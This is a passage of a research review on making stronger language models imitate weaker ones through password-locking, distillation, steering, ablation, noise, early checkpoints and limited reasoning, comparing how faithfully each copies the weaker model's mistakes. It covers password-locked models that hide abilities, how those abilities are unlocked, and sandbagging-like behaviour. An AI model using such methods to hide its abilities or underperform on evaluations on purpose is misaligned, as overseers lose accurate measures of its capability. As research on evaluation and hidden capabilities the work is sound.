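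A weak model has many separate gaps, so teaching it biology probably would not improve its answers about law. The locked model behaves more as if a single general switch controlled whether it performs at its full ability. The lock also spread across subjects: when Greenblatt and colleagues left one subject out of the locking data, the model still did badly in it, despite having been trained on none of the weak model's answers there. A locked model may therefore do badly in an omitted subject even if the weak model it imitates does well in it.

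Locked models can sometimes recover their abilities without being given correct examples. Greenblatt and colleagues also rewarded these models for correct answers. In one method, the model attempted 640 problems, trained on its 64 best answers and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the ability to write and criticise code. It worked less well in mathematics, where the model was imitating Pythia-1B, which solved so few problems that there was little to reward. A model that accurately imitates a very weak one may therefore stay weak for longer under this kind of training.

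But it may not stay weak indefinitely. Misra and colleagues trained all 361 of their fine-tuned models with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The worst had lost almost all its accuracy beforehand. Afterwards, even the lowest-scoring model was within two percentage points of the 60.71% achieved by the model that had trained on correct solutions. They used about 320,000 attempts per model, ten times as many as in the 50 rounds above, which may explain why a poor start mattered so little.

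Reinforcement learning also raised the score of the model trained on correct solutions by about 17 points, so it taught new skills as well as undoing the damage. Still, the inserted mistakes had almost no effect on the final scores. If an experimenter builds a stand-in this way and then rewards it for correct answers, its weakness will probably disappear.

### Would it help to lock a model from the start?

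Greenblatt and colleagues locked their models by fine-tuning, which usually makes small changes to a model that already has an ability. This might explain why the models unlocked so easily. To check, the researchers trained small models from scratch on an artificial task, in which the model receives four digits and the names of two functions and must apply the functions in order. The "strong" answers use all 32 functions correctly, while the "weak" answers treat 16 of them as if they did nothing, a precise gap like never carrying in addition.

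Some models learned the strong answers first and were locked afterwards, while others trained on the mixture of strong and weak answers from the beginning. The second group needed two to four times as many correct examples to unlock to the same extent, but that number was still small, and they all unlocked eventually. Both groups had to learn all 32 functions, because the password half of the training set required them.

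Training a password-locked model to answer at full ability when given the password may make it unusually easy to unlock, since this keeps the hidden ability in use throughout training. A model that only stands in for a weaker system doesn't need this part of the training. A researcher could train the strong model on the weaker system's answers alone and hope that the unused ability fades.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested almost exactly this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, under conditions that favour imitation. In one experiment, they trained one model on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and a second on addition and subtraction only, so the second was genuinely weaker. They then fine-tuned the first model on all four operations to reproduce the second one's probabilities for every possible next piece of text, until their outputs were almost identical.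 These probabilities carry far more information than the second model's answers alone. They ran a parallel experiment with 100-million-parameter language models, where the skill to remove was Korean.

The imitator matched the weaker model's mistakes almost perfectly. Lee and colleagues then trained both models on the missing skill. The imitator learned it quickly, while the weaker model learned it much more slowly. A third model, trained from random weights to copy the weaker model's outputs, also learned slowly. The difference therefore came from the imitator's starting weights, and it did not show in the imitator's outputs beforehand.

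The models were small, and each imitator had the same design as its target. An imitator larger than its target would have spare capacity, which could leave even more of its old ability in place. The result is strong evidence that a model can match another's outputs without matching what causes them, but we can't infer from it how quickly a much larger model would recover.

Starting from random weights solves the problem at a price, because the researcher has to train a whole new model. Lee and colleagues propose a compromise. They first suppress the skill by ordinary means, then partly damage a copy of the suppressed model and train the copy to reproduce the suppressed model's outputs. The damaged weights are

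θ_damaged = (1 − α) × θ_suppressed + α × β × N

where θ_suppressed stands for the suppressed model's weights, N is random noise, β sets the size of the noise, and α sets how much of the old model to replace. With α at 0 the old weights remain intact. With α and β both at 1 nothing of them survives. At its strongest setting, the method resisted relearning as well as a model that had never seen the unwanted material, using 60 to 80% of the computing power needed to train that model from scratch. More damage makes the weakness more durable but requires more training to repair everything else. The extra training is worthwhile only if the experiment itself will go on training the stand-in.

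## Do steering and ablation produce a weaker model or a damaged one?

Lee and colleagues damaged a model's weights and then retrained it to repair everything except the unwanted skill. Steering and ablation also interfere directly with a network, but usually without repair afterwards, so the model may lose far more than the experimenter intended. For example, a small model that cannot carry still answers with a number and gets 42 + 36 right, since that sum needs no carrying, but a damaged large model may do neither.

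### How steering works

A steering vector comes from comparing a model's activations on two sets of inputs. To make one for carrying, a researcher could collect worked sums that carry correctly and the same sums with the carry left out. The researcher runs the model on both sets and records the activations at one layer. In a 7-billion-parameter model such as Llama 2, these are 4,096 numbers for each piece of text. The vector v is the average difference:

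v = average of (h⁺ − h⁻)

Here h⁺ stands for the activations on a correct sum and h⁻ for those on its faulty counterpart. Anything the two sets share, such as being about addition, cancels out, but accidental differences remain. For example, leaving out the carry always makes the total smaller, so this vector might partly represent "larger totals" rather than "carrying".

When the model answers a new question, the researcher changes its activations x at the chosen layer to

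x′ = x + αv

The coefficient α sets the strength and direction of the steering. A positive α should push the model towards carrying, a negative α should push it away, and an α of zero leaves the model unchanged.

Steering adds a vector at a chosen layer, and the best layer differs between models. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, searched every layer of four models to find where steering best changed seven behaviours, such as flattery and refusal. The best layers were between 11 and 16 in the three models with 32 layers, and between 17 and 19 in the fourth, which had 28. The same α can also change the activations slightly at one layer and drastically at another, because their usual length differs between layers. Raj therefore also reports the length of the added vector as a fraction of the activations' usual length.

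### A skill vector in chess

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, used steering to make a model play worse. He trained two small language models, with 8 and 16 layers, to predict the next character in records of 16 million Lichess games. Knowing how good the players are helps with this task, and the models apparently learned to estimate it. A linear probe of the 16-layer model's activations distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for an untrained network.

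Karvonen then averaged the activations separately over 2,000 high-skill games and 2,000 low-skill games and subtracted one average from the other to get a skill vector. He subtracted this vector from the models' activations while they played 5,000 games against the lowest level of Stockfish, rated about 1300. The table shows their win rates, with draws counting as half a win.

| Model | Normal play | Skill vector subtracted |
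|---|---|---|
| 16 layers | 69.6% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers | 49.6% | 5.5% |

By the standard rating formula, both falls are worth about 490 rating points. Yet more than 98% of the models' moves were still legal, so they were playing bad chess rather than producing nonsense. Only with a much larger vector did they make illegal moves and print random characters. (Adding the vector instead of subtracting it could restore strong play in unusual positions.)

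Subtracting the vector looks more promising than limiting Stockfish's search depth, because the vector comes from differences between weak and strong human play. The subtraction may make the model predict moves as if the players were weak, much like lowering the rating input in Maia-2. But a win rate cannot confirm this, and Karvonen did not compare the steered models' moves with those of weak players.

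His two models could also be used to test how well steering imitates a weaker model. Both were trained on the same games for the same number of passes, and the 8-layer model is genuinely weaker. A researcher could subtract enough of the vector to lower the 16-layer model's win rate to 49.6%, then check whether the two models make the same mistakes in the same positions. Karvonen did not run this comparison either.

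### Steering away the ability to code

Chess skill is unusually easy to isolate because every game in the training data is an example of stronger or weaker play. In *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, Van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024) tried to remove a broader skill, coding, from Llama 2 7B Chat. They averaged the model's activations separately on ordinary text and on code, then added the text average and subtracted the code average while the model ran. They measured how often its top prediction for the next token was correct, using 500,000 tokens of ordinary text and 500,000 of code.

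Steering at layer 15 could reduce accuracy on code to 60% of its normal level, but accuracy on ordinary text then fell to 80%. With gentler steering, a 10% loss on code came with only a 3% loss on text. Steering therefore became less selective as it got stronger, with the ratio of code loss to text loss falling from more than 3:1 to 2:1. This is a drawback when imitating a much weaker system, because that requires a large loss.

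As a control, van der Weij and colleagues shuffled the numbers in each vector, which kept its size but made its direction meaningless. The shuffled vectors did about as well as the real ones at the less successful layers. At those layers, steering seems to have done little more than any disturbance of the same size would.

Steering against code at layer 0, the start of the network, made the model better at code. Van der Weij and colleagues offer an explanation that they call speculative and did not test. Parts of a language model can suppress a word that earlier layers already predict and that has appeared earlier in the text. If steering hides the signs of code at the start, this suppression may not happen. A vector made to weaken a skill can therefore improve it, so an experimenter has to measure the vector's effect at each layer.

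The choice of examples may matter more than the choice of layer. Karvonen compared good and bad performance at one task, whereas van der Weij and colleagues compared two kinds of text. Their vector may therefore push the model towards predicting prose where code should come next. A weak programmer would still write code, but with faults, so it would make more sense to compare working programs with a weak programmer's attempts at the same problems.

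### What else does the model lose?

Two later studies measured the side effects of steering more broadly. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, ranging from personality traits to impersonating Marie Curie, and compared the results with prompting. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100. Steered answers averaged 49.3 for coherence and 44.0 for relevance to the question, while prompted answers averaged about 88 and about 80. The steered model often repeated itself or went off topic.

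These averages probably make steering look worse than it needs to be. They cover all of Bas and Novak's trials, which steered only at layer 15 and used strengths from 1 to 20, many of them apparently too high to be useful. As the strength increased, the intended behaviour first became more pronounced and then faded, while coherence fell throughout. An experimenter who stopped at a moderate strength would get more coherent answers.

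The differences between kinds of behaviour are harder to explain away. Steered answers scored 90.8 for showing the intended personality trait, slightly above the 87.9 the same model scored when prompted. For impersonating public figures, steered answers scored only 51.4, compared with 89.1 for prompting. Bas and Novak conclude that steering can change a model's tendencies but cannot supply detailed knowledge. Imitating a particular small model is probably more like impersonating a public figure than like being more agreeable, since the experimenter wants the imitation to match what the small model does and doesn't know.

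Raj decided in advance to allow losses of at most 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on three tests of general ability. Within each limit, he looked for the strength with the largest effect on each of the seven behaviours, in both directions and in all four models, which gave 56 cases per limit. He then checked the chosen strengths on new questions. A case passed if the behaviour still changed and the losses stayed within the limit.

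| Allowed loss | Cases with a usable strength | Cases that passed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 of 24 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 of 55 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 of 56 (76.8%) |

The poor result for the 1-point limit may be partly due to the strictness of the test. Raj required the lower end of the confidence interval to stay within the limit, which is difficult with such a small limit, even if steering does no harm.

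The chosen strengths also caused damage outside the three tests. With a 3-point limit, scores on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, fell by 10.24 points on average, although none of the seven behaviours involved arithmetic. The estimate is rough because Raj used only 64 of the problems, and in 42 of the 56 cases the change was within the margin of error. But it shows how a stand-in could match its target on the tests used to tune it and still be much too weak, or too strong, on other tasks.

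The vectors carried information about the behaviours, since they raised the probability of the intended answer by about 12 percentage points, whereas random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. But in longer written answers, steering towards hallucination (inventing facts) and steering away from it both raised the hallucination score slightly, from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a scale from 0 to 4. One plausible reason is that a strong enough push in any direction makes a model less accurate, though the difference is small and an AI judge assigned the scores.

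### Why incoherence is a poor imitation of weakness

A weak but coherent model fails because of something in the question, such as an addition that needs a carry. Strong steering may garble a model's answers regardless of the question. A model garbled this way can still match the target's score, but it will have a flat difficulty profile and a κ of about 0, like any stand-in that fails at random.

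A weaker model and a damaged one will also give different wrong answers. A weaker model might label 47 + 38 as 75, which is a believable mistake, and a strong model trained on many such labels might learn never to carry. If a damaged model produces "47 47 47" instead, there is no rule to learn, and both a person and a strong model could easily see that the label is worthless. An experiment with an incoherent supervisor would therefore probably make bad supervision look easier to overcome than it is.

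Real weak models can be incoherent too, as Greenblatt and colleagues found with theirs. A degraded model should be as coherent as the weak model it imitates. Checking this means scoring both on tasks the weak model can still do, such as answering with a number and adding 42 and 36.

### Removing or disturbing parts of a network

Ablation sets the output of chosen parts of a network to zero, or sometimes to its average value. Pruning removes weights permanently, usually to make a model cheaper to run. A researcher can also add random noise to weights or activations, which distorts a part without silencing it and can be made weaker or stronger. (Noise can have the opposite effect on a model that hides an ability, and researchers have used it to reveal such abilities.)

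The abilities a model loses depend largely on which parts the researcher removes. Parts picked at random are likely to serve many abilities. Selective pruning removes the parts that matter more for the unwanted skill than for everything else. Van der Weij and colleagues report that it was substantially better than their steering at removing coding ability while preserving performance on ordinary text.

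Engineers who compress models by pruning or quantisation try to keep the score the same. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) found that even when the score barely moves, many answers change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. A compressed model might lose six correct answers, gain six others and finish with the same score. Compression therefore does more than remove the model's ability to answer its hardest questions. The gains are a problem for a stand-in, which may start to solve items that both the original model and the target get wrong.

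Dutta and colleagues also found that compressed models wrote significantly worse free-form answers, even when their benchmark accuracy was similar. If an experimenter compresses a model until its multiple-choice score matches the target's, it may be too weak at tasks that require writing, such as criticising another model's work.

*What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) proposes a way to find the images that classifiers label differently after compression. For each image, the test compares the most common answer from many pruned classifiers with the most common answer from many unpruned ones, and selects the image if the two differ. Comparing groups filters out chance variation between individual networks, and the test doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

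The same idea would be useful for stand-ins. A researcher could ablate different random parts in each of 20 copies of a model, then compare the copies' most common answers with the target's. If one copy resembles the target but the group does not, the resemblance is probably luck.

### Damaged models and people with aphasia

Two studies by overlapping groups compared a damaged model with people who have aphasia, a loss of language ability, often after a stroke. In the Philadelphia Naming Test, patients name 175 pictures, and clinicians sort the responses into seven categories. Two of these are correct answers and failures to respond. The table shows the other five, with examples from the damaged model.

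| Category | Relation to the right word | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | Real word, similar meaning | "corn" for peas |
| Formal | Real word, similar sound | "pair" for pear |
| Mixed | Real word, similar meaning and sound | "pencil" for pen |
| Unrelated | Real word, no similarity | "ideas" for tractor |
| Neologism | Not a real word | "sassd" for tractor |

Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, damaged LLaVA 1.6, a model that answers questions about images. They left the part that processes images intact and added noise to one layer of the language part at a time:

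damaged weight = w × (1 + ε)

Here w is the original weight and ε is a random number with an average of zero and a standard deviation between 1.1 and 2.0. This damage is severe, since even a standard deviation of 1.1 changes the sign of about 18% of the affected weights. Yang and colleagues tested 4,000 combinations of layer, share of the layer affected and amount of noise, and ran each one 50 times.

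The type of error depended on which layers were damaged. Noise in early layers mostly left the model unable to respond, noise in middle and later layers produced semantic errors, and strong noise in the last layers produced invented words. All seven categories appeared, six of them in proportions typical of patients. The exception was formal errors, which made up at most about 8% of responses, even in the most susceptible layer, compared with an average of 38% among patients who made mainly formal errors.

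Yang and colleagues had 200,000 damaged models to choose from for each of the 278 patients. For 97.8% of patients, they found one that matched the patient's counts in at least six of the seven categories, to within the amount people vary between two tests. In a more demanding check, they drew only five settings at random. At least one of the five matched six categories for 34.9% of patients, compared with 25.8% when they drew each category's count independently. So the damaged models did combine errors somewhat as patients do, but the 97.8% match rate makes the resemblance look much stronger than it is.

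In an earlier phase with 81 patients, they compared noise with two ways of silencing units completely, which they call ablation and zero perturbation. Noise matched at least six categories for 80.7% of patients, compared with 56.2% for ablation and 54.2% for zero perturbation. They think noise did better because partial damage still allows answers that are nearly right. The comparison is shaky, though, because something other than the kind of damage must have affected the results. They describe the two silencing methods as functionally equivalent, yet one matched all seven categories for 26.5% of patients and the other for only 6.7%.

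Yang and colleagues cite a less favourable result from Roll and colleagues (2026), who damaged five text-only models and found that their symptoms were largely unlike human aphasia.

Counts of each error type don't show which pictures caused the errors. Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues therefore compared LLaVA with 88 patients picture by picture in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients* (2026). They used eight categories, separating invented words that sound like the right word ("nonwords") from those that don't ("neologisms").

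The researchers made their predictions from the model's design before looking at the patients' data. A person naming a picture first selects a word by its meaning and then assembles its sounds. LLaVA also selects among words with related meanings, but it builds them from common groups of letters and has no step that deals with sound. The researchers therefore expected the model and the patients to make meaning-based errors on the same pictures, but did not expect this overlap for formal errors or neologisms.

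The results fitted this prediction. For six categories, including correct answers and nonwords, the rank correlation between the model's rates and the patients' across the 175 pictures was between 0.32 and 0.50. For formal errors and neologisms it was 0.11 and 0.08, neither distinguishable from zero. Before any damage, the correlation for correct answers was only 0.13, which may be partly because the intact model got so few pictures wrong that there was little to correlate.

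These figures average the model's responses over thousands of kinds of damage and the patients' responses over the whole group. They changed very little when Yang and colleagues repeated the test with different random noise, as expected for averages over so many settings. A stand-in is a single damaged model with a single target, so matches to individual patients are more relevant. When Yang and colleagues searched all the settings for the best match to each patient, the correlation for correct answers averaged 0.355.

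The model's mistakes differed from the patients' even on pictures that were hard for both. When failures to respond were excluded, the patients' most common type of error was never the same as the model's. The difficulty of pictures for the model correlated more strongly with their difficulty for patients when the names were long (0.66) than when they were short (0.42). But patients who struggled with a long word often said something that sounded like it, while the model gave no answer or an unrelated string of letters.

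### Errors that a design rules out

Damage can distort a model's existing processes but cannot add new ones. LLaVA produced "pair" for pear, so an occasional answer can look like a sound-based error. But LLaVA has no step that handles sound, so there is no reason to expect it to make such errors as often as patients do, or on the same pictures.

A stand-in can also have difficulties that its target does not. LLaVA often failed to name the pictures of a ball, an iron and a rake, which patients named correctly. It had misread the images, so these failures had nothing to do with language.

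A simulated pupil has similar limits. A real pupil may lose count on their fingers or misread a digit in their own handwriting. A language model that receives typed sums does neither, and adding noise will not make it fail on the particular sums where a pupil's handwriting is worst. Prompting or fine-tuning could make it write the same wrong answers, but only if someone already knows them.

When the target is a smaller language model, the two designs are much closer and fewer errors are ruled out, but they may still differ in ways that matter. For example, if the small model processes 47 as one unit and the large model processes it as a 4 and a 7, they may make different addition mistakes however carefully someone damages the large one. A target from the same family that splits text the same way avoids this problem.

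## Does less training or less inference compute make a model fail like a weaker one?

A few correct examples can unlock an ability that training has hidden, but not one that never formed. An early checkpoint therefore looks like an ideal stand-in for a weaker model, since it lacks the skills that form later in training. Limiting inference compute does not have this advantage, because the model keeps everything it has learned and only has less compute for applying it.

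Neither early Leela versions nor depth-limited Stockfish played like weak people, but a smaller language model may be an easier target.

### How an early checkpoint differs from a finished small model

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Developers usually lower it towards the end so that the weights can settle. A checkpoint from the middle of a run has not had this final phase, and it does worse than a model that finished training on the same amount of text.

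In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) compared models trained from start to finish on 20 or 40 billion tokens (short pieces of text) with checkpoints that had seen the same number of tokens in a 160-billion-token run. They fine-tuned all the models on the same 100,000 examples before testing them on mathematics. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on general language tasks and on the easiest level of MATH, a set of competition problems.

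| Model | General tasks | MATH, one attempt | MATH, any of 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished, 20 billion tokens | 46.43 | 2.75 | 17.85 |
| Checkpoint, 20 billion tokens | 46.07 | 2.52 | 11.44 |
| Finished, 40 billion tokens | 49.38 | 2.97 | 17.96 |
| Checkpoint, 40 billion tokens | 49.06 | 1.37 | 9.38 |

The checkpoints nearly matched the finished models on general tasks but did much worse in mathematics. The 40-billion-token checkpoint beat the finished 20-billion-token model on general tasks but solved only about half as many mathematics problems in 16 attempts. An experimenter who chose a checkpoint by its general score could end up with a stand-in far too weak at mathematics. All these models solved few problems, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Qi and colleagues warn against using such checkpoints as proxies for fully trained smaller models.

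One possible remedy is to train the checkpoint a little longer while lowering the learning rate. Another is to train the large model from scratch on less text, with a complete learning-rate schedule. Qi and colleagues trained models of 1 and 4 billion parameters this way. After 80 billion tokens of general text, followed by the same mathematical training, the larger model solved 11.3% of mathematics problems at the first attempt and the smaller one 12.1%. On other reasoning tasks they scored 24.8% and 25.4%. With 160 billion tokens of general text, the larger model solved 22.0% of the mathematics problems and the smaller one 12.8%. A large model with too little training can score like a small one on two different kinds of test, but these figures don't show whether the two models fail the same questions.

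Early checkpoints also usually lack instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to answer requests, so they may not attempt the questions. The experimenter can put worked examples in the prompt or fine-tune both the checkpoint and the small model on the same examples. However, fine-tuning on examples of correct carrying could teach the checkpoint the skill it is supposed to lack.

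The stage of training a checkpoint comes from matters. Before reinforcement learning, the 4-billion-parameter model trained on 160 billion tokens solved 22.0% of problems on the first attempt but 47.6% within 16 attempts. Reinforcement learning raised its first-attempt score to 27.8%. Qi and colleagues conclude that this stage mainly makes a model more confident in correct answers it could already produce. A checkpoint from just before reinforcement learning may therefore be unreliable at a skill without lacking it. An experimenter who wants a model that never learned the skill has to use a checkpoint from the earlier stage, when the model was learning to predict text.

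### Pairing models by their loss

To find the checkpoint that corresponds to a particular small model, researchers can compare how well the two predict text. The usual measure is the loss:

loss = average of −ln(p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 2.2 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among nine equally likely tokens.

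A small model's loss falls during training and then levels off. A larger model reaches the same loss and keeps improving, so the checkpoint whose loss is closest to the small model's final loss is the match for the small model. The two models must train on the same text and split it into the same tokens, or their losses will not be comparable. Matching by the amount of text seen would not work, because a larger model learns more from the same text.

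*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) compared checkpoints of OPT, a family of models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 74 multiple-choice tasks. Each prompt included two worked examples. Models with the same perplexity had similar average accuracy, whatever their size.

Xia and colleagues also followed 102,350 individual predictions on text from books and grouped them by whether a model was still improving on them, had stopped changing or was getting worse. At equal perplexity, models of different sizes mostly had similar average results on each group. They conclude that models of all sizes learn the same things in the same order. If so, an early checkpoint of a large model should lack roughly what a fully trained small model lacks.

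Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) reached a similar result in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, with models they trained themselves. They tested checkpoints of models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 12 English and Chinese tasks. On each task, the scores of all three models fell on a single curve when plotted against loss.

On four of the tasks, including MMLU and the GSM8K word problems, no model did better than guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2. Two models with higher losses would both get about 25% on MMLU, which has four options per question, but only because both were guessing. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models, with up to 6 billion parameters, on up to 500 billion tokens, and all of them stayed close to chance on these four tasks. For targets this weak, an experimenter needs easier questions to test whether a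 stand-in makes the same mistakes.

### Does equal loss mean equal mistakes?

Because loss is an average, two models can have the same loss and different weaknesses. Suppose a fully trained small model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 on a plain sum and 0.28 on a sum with a carry, while a checkpoint of a larger model gives the right answer 0.5 on both. Each model's average loss over the two sums is about 0.69, but only the small model has a specific problem with carrying.

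Xia and colleagues found real differences of this kind by generating text that small models predict better than large ones. At each step, they chose from the tokens to which the 125-million-parameter model gave a higher probability than the 30-billion-parameter model did. The text was grammatical but odd. For example, it continued "Fortunately, the day wasn't all" with "that great", although "fortunately" suggests good news.

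Early in training, models of every size got better at predicting text selected to bring out differences between them. The smallest model kept improving, while the larger ones later got worse. Models with the same overall perplexity gave this text different probabilities, so they were not interchangeable. Because of how the text was selected, these results don't show how common such differences are. But an experimenter who wants to imitate a particular small model needs to reproduce its peculiarities.

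The evidence also conflicts on whether equal loss always gives equal scores. Du and colleagues examined published curves for Meta's LLaMA models and found that, early in its training, the 65-billion-parameter model did worse than smaller models with the same loss. They suspect this comes from how Meta smoothed the curves. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) reports instead that larger models do better than smaller ones at equal loss.

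Du and colleagues point out that this result concerns models fine-tuned for each task and models close to the lowest loss they can reach, which most large language models are not. The result is still a reason for caution in experiments that train the stand-in. An early checkpoint of a large model has used only a small part of its capacity, so it may learn from new examples faster than the small model it replaces.

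Xia et al. and Du et al. report only averages, so their results don't give κ. Measuring it would take fairly little compute with Pythia, a family of open models with 154 public checkpoints for each size. A researcher could pair the finished 160-million-parameter model with the checkpoint of the 1-billion-parameter model that has the same loss, then compare their answers one by one. Other researchers have already retrained the 160-million-parameter model from different random starting points, and those copies could serve as the baseline.

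### A mistake that only early checkpoints make

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, describe a mistake that Pythia models make early in training and later stop making. The task is to continue sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the name that appears once. They measured how often a model gave Mary a higher probability than John, so random guessing would score 50%.

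After 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, the 160-million-parameter model chose correctly only 31.7% of the time. Accuracy also fell below chance in nine other training runs of the same model, to an average of 27.7%. During the same period, the model was getting better at predicting ordinary text, with its loss falling from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000. By the end of training, it nearly always chose correctly.

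Dahiya and Blondin traced the mistake to the model's attention heads, the parts of the network that move information from one place in the text to another. Some heads learned early to copy the repeated name into the answer, and another head learned later to suppress it. That later head gave less than 1% of its attention to the second "John" when the model was at its worst, and 85% a thousand steps later.

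The researchers then replaced only this head's weights in the early checkpoint with its weights from the end of training, which raised accuracy to 68.7%. The same replacement gave 89.3% accuracy in the 410-million-parameter model and 81.0% in the 1-billion-parameter model. The researchers conclude that the early checkpoint has learned to copy names but not yet when to avoid copying them, so it is not running a weaker version of the finished mechanism.

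At this point in training, the 1-billion-parameter model usually assigns a higher probability to the wrong name than to the right one, while a fully trained model about a sixth of its size almost never does. The larger model would be a poor stand-in for the smaller one on these sentences, and researchers would not be able to tell this from its loss, which is improving.

The checkpoint would also look like it was sandbagging, because it scores well below chance and improves when researchers add noise to certain activations. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced the activations at the second "John" with random numbers, the 160-million-parameter checkpoint went from preferring the wrong name on average to slightly preferring the right one. In the finished model, the same change eliminated the preference for the right name. The early checkpoint wasn't sandbagging, since it had barely begun learning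 to suppress the repeated name.

Matching by loss would probably avoid this dip, which occurs in about the first 2% of training. But other skills may develop at other times, and a model with a normal score can have a similar problem. In another test, models had to complete a war's end year with one later than its start year. At step 1,000, the 410-million-parameter model was already slightly better than chance, at 55.3%. Yet its answers improved when its information about the start year was replaced with information from a different question, so it was using that information badly.

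### Do models from one family make the same kinds of mistakes?

The evidence on kinds of mistakes comes from finished models. *CritICL* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) collected wrong answers to mathematics problems from small and large Qwen and Llama models. GPT-4o-mini labelled each wrong answer with up to five kinds of failure, and the researchers merged similar labels. They then compared how the kinds of failure ranked by frequency in small and large models.

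| Smaller models | Large model | Rank correlation | Shared among the ten most common kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 72B | 0.79 | 7 |
| Qwen 7B | Qwen 72B | 0.84 | 8 |
| Three small Qwen models combined | Qwen 72B | 0.91 | 9 |
| Llama 1B | Llama 70B | 0.74 | 7 |
| Llama 8B | Llama 70B | 0.81 | 8 |
| Three small Llama models combined | Llama 70B | 0.88 | 9 |
| Three small Llama models combined | Qwen 72B | 0.46 | 4 |
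| Three small Qwen models combined | Llama 70B | 0.43 | 4 |

The highest correlations come from combining three small models, but a stand-in normally has a single target, so the correlations for individual models, between 0.74 and 0.84, are more relevant. These are still much higher than the correlations across families. The labels seem reasonably reliable, since GPT-4o-mini agreed with human labellers almost as well as the humans agreed with each other.

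However, two models can make the same kinds of mistakes on different questions. Suppose each makes 30 arithmetic slips and 10 misreadings on a test of 100 word problems, but they never fail the same problem. Their rankings match, yet their κ is −0.67.

The result is a reason to choose a stand-in from the target's own family. Wu and colleagues suggest that models in a family fail alike because they share features such as network design, tokenizer, and training methods. An early checkpoint has most of these features, but usually not the instruction tuning. Restricting a finished model's reasoning keeps all of them but may change the mix of mistakes. For example, a model that cannot write out its working will presumably skip more steps. Ranking a degraded model's mistakes in the same way would show whether it still fails like the smaller models in its family.

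### What less reasoning takes away

A language model has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces the next token. Written reasoning gets around this limit because each intermediate result the model writes down becomes part of its input for the next step. Without written reasoning, the model has to complete every step internally before it answers.

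Recalling a single fact usually takes no step-by-step reasoning. A large model that has to answer at once can still name the capital of Burkina Faso, while a small model that never learned it cannot work it out by reasoning for longer. Less reasoning should therefore hurt a large model most on long problems and leave most of its knowledge intact. Recall and reasoning are not fully separate, because some questions require one fact to find another.

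A test with 25 questions of each of four kinds shows how this could affect a comparison. The small model is allowed to write out its steps but cannot carry digits. The large model can carry but must answer immediately, and in this simplified example it always loses track on questions with four operations.

| Question | Correct answer | Small model, steps written | Large model, no steps |
|---|---|---|---|
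| 42 + 36 | 78 | Right | Right |
| 47 + 38 | 85 | Wrong (75) | Right |
| 42 + 36 − 21 − 12 + 30 | 75 | Right | Wrong |
| 47 + 38 − 21 − 12 + 30 | 82 | Wrong (72) | Wrong |

Both models score 50%. They are both right on 25 questions and both wrong on 25, so they agree on half of the test. Two unrelated models with these scores would agree equally often, so their κ is 0. Even on the questions both get wrong, they fail differently, since the small model's answer is always ten too low, while the large model's could be anything.

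A large model without written reasoning would better imitate a small model that used the right method but sometimes made mistakes in carrying it out. If the small model gets each step right 90% of the time, it will solve 90% of one-step problems, 66% of four-step problems and 35% of ten-step problems. The large model's accuracy might fall similarly as problems get longer. It could then match the small model's accuracy at each length, although the two might still fail different problems.

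The way the experimenter limits reasoning also matters. A strict token limit can cut the model off before it answers, and a blank is no better than garbled text as a substitute for a small model's believable mistake. Asking for brief reasoning, or using a low-effort setting where the developer offers one, avoids most blanks but leaves the model some control over how much it reasons. Any limit is also hard to enforce when the task calls for a long answer. For example, a model asked to criticise a proof can work through the proof in its criticism.

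Less reasoning might help a model stay in a role it has been prompted to play. A model like o1 might leave more of its deliberate mistakes uncorrected if it had less room to check its work. But an experimenter would still have to test whether real pupils make the same mistakes.

### Fewer attempts at each question

Experimenters can also reduce the number of answers a model generates. A common method is to generate several answers and take the most frequent one. Generating a single answer instead weakens a model only slightly. In tests by Qi and colleagues, the 4-billion-parameter model trained on 160 billion tokens scored 26.4% in mathematics with a vote among 16 answers and 22.0% with a single answer. The 1-billion-parameter model trained on the same amount of general text scored 14.2% even with 16 answers.

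Wu and colleagues found an even larger gap on MATH. Qwen 72B scored about 80.5% with one answer and 83.2% with a vote among five, while Qwen 32B scored 58.6% with a vote among seven. Both studies generated the single answers at temperature 0 and the voted answers at temperature 1. A single answer at temperature 1 might score lower, but it would have to score much lower to match the smaller model.

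Removing the vote also changes which questions a model fails. Suppose a vote among five answers succeeds only when at least three are correct. Voting then raises a 70% chance of getting a question right in one attempt to 84%, but lowers a 30% chance to 16%. Going from five answers to one therefore makes the model worse on fairly easy questions but better on hard ones, whereas a loss of ability would not improve its results on hard questions.

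The effect is different when a reliable checker picks out a correct answer whenever there is one. Reducing the number of attempts from 16 to one then lowers the model's chance of success from 56% to 5% on a hard question, and from almost 100% to 90% on an easy one. The model loses far more on the hard question, as a weaker model would. Experimenters who reduce the number of attempts should therefore consider how the system chooses among them.

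### Matching search to human thinking time

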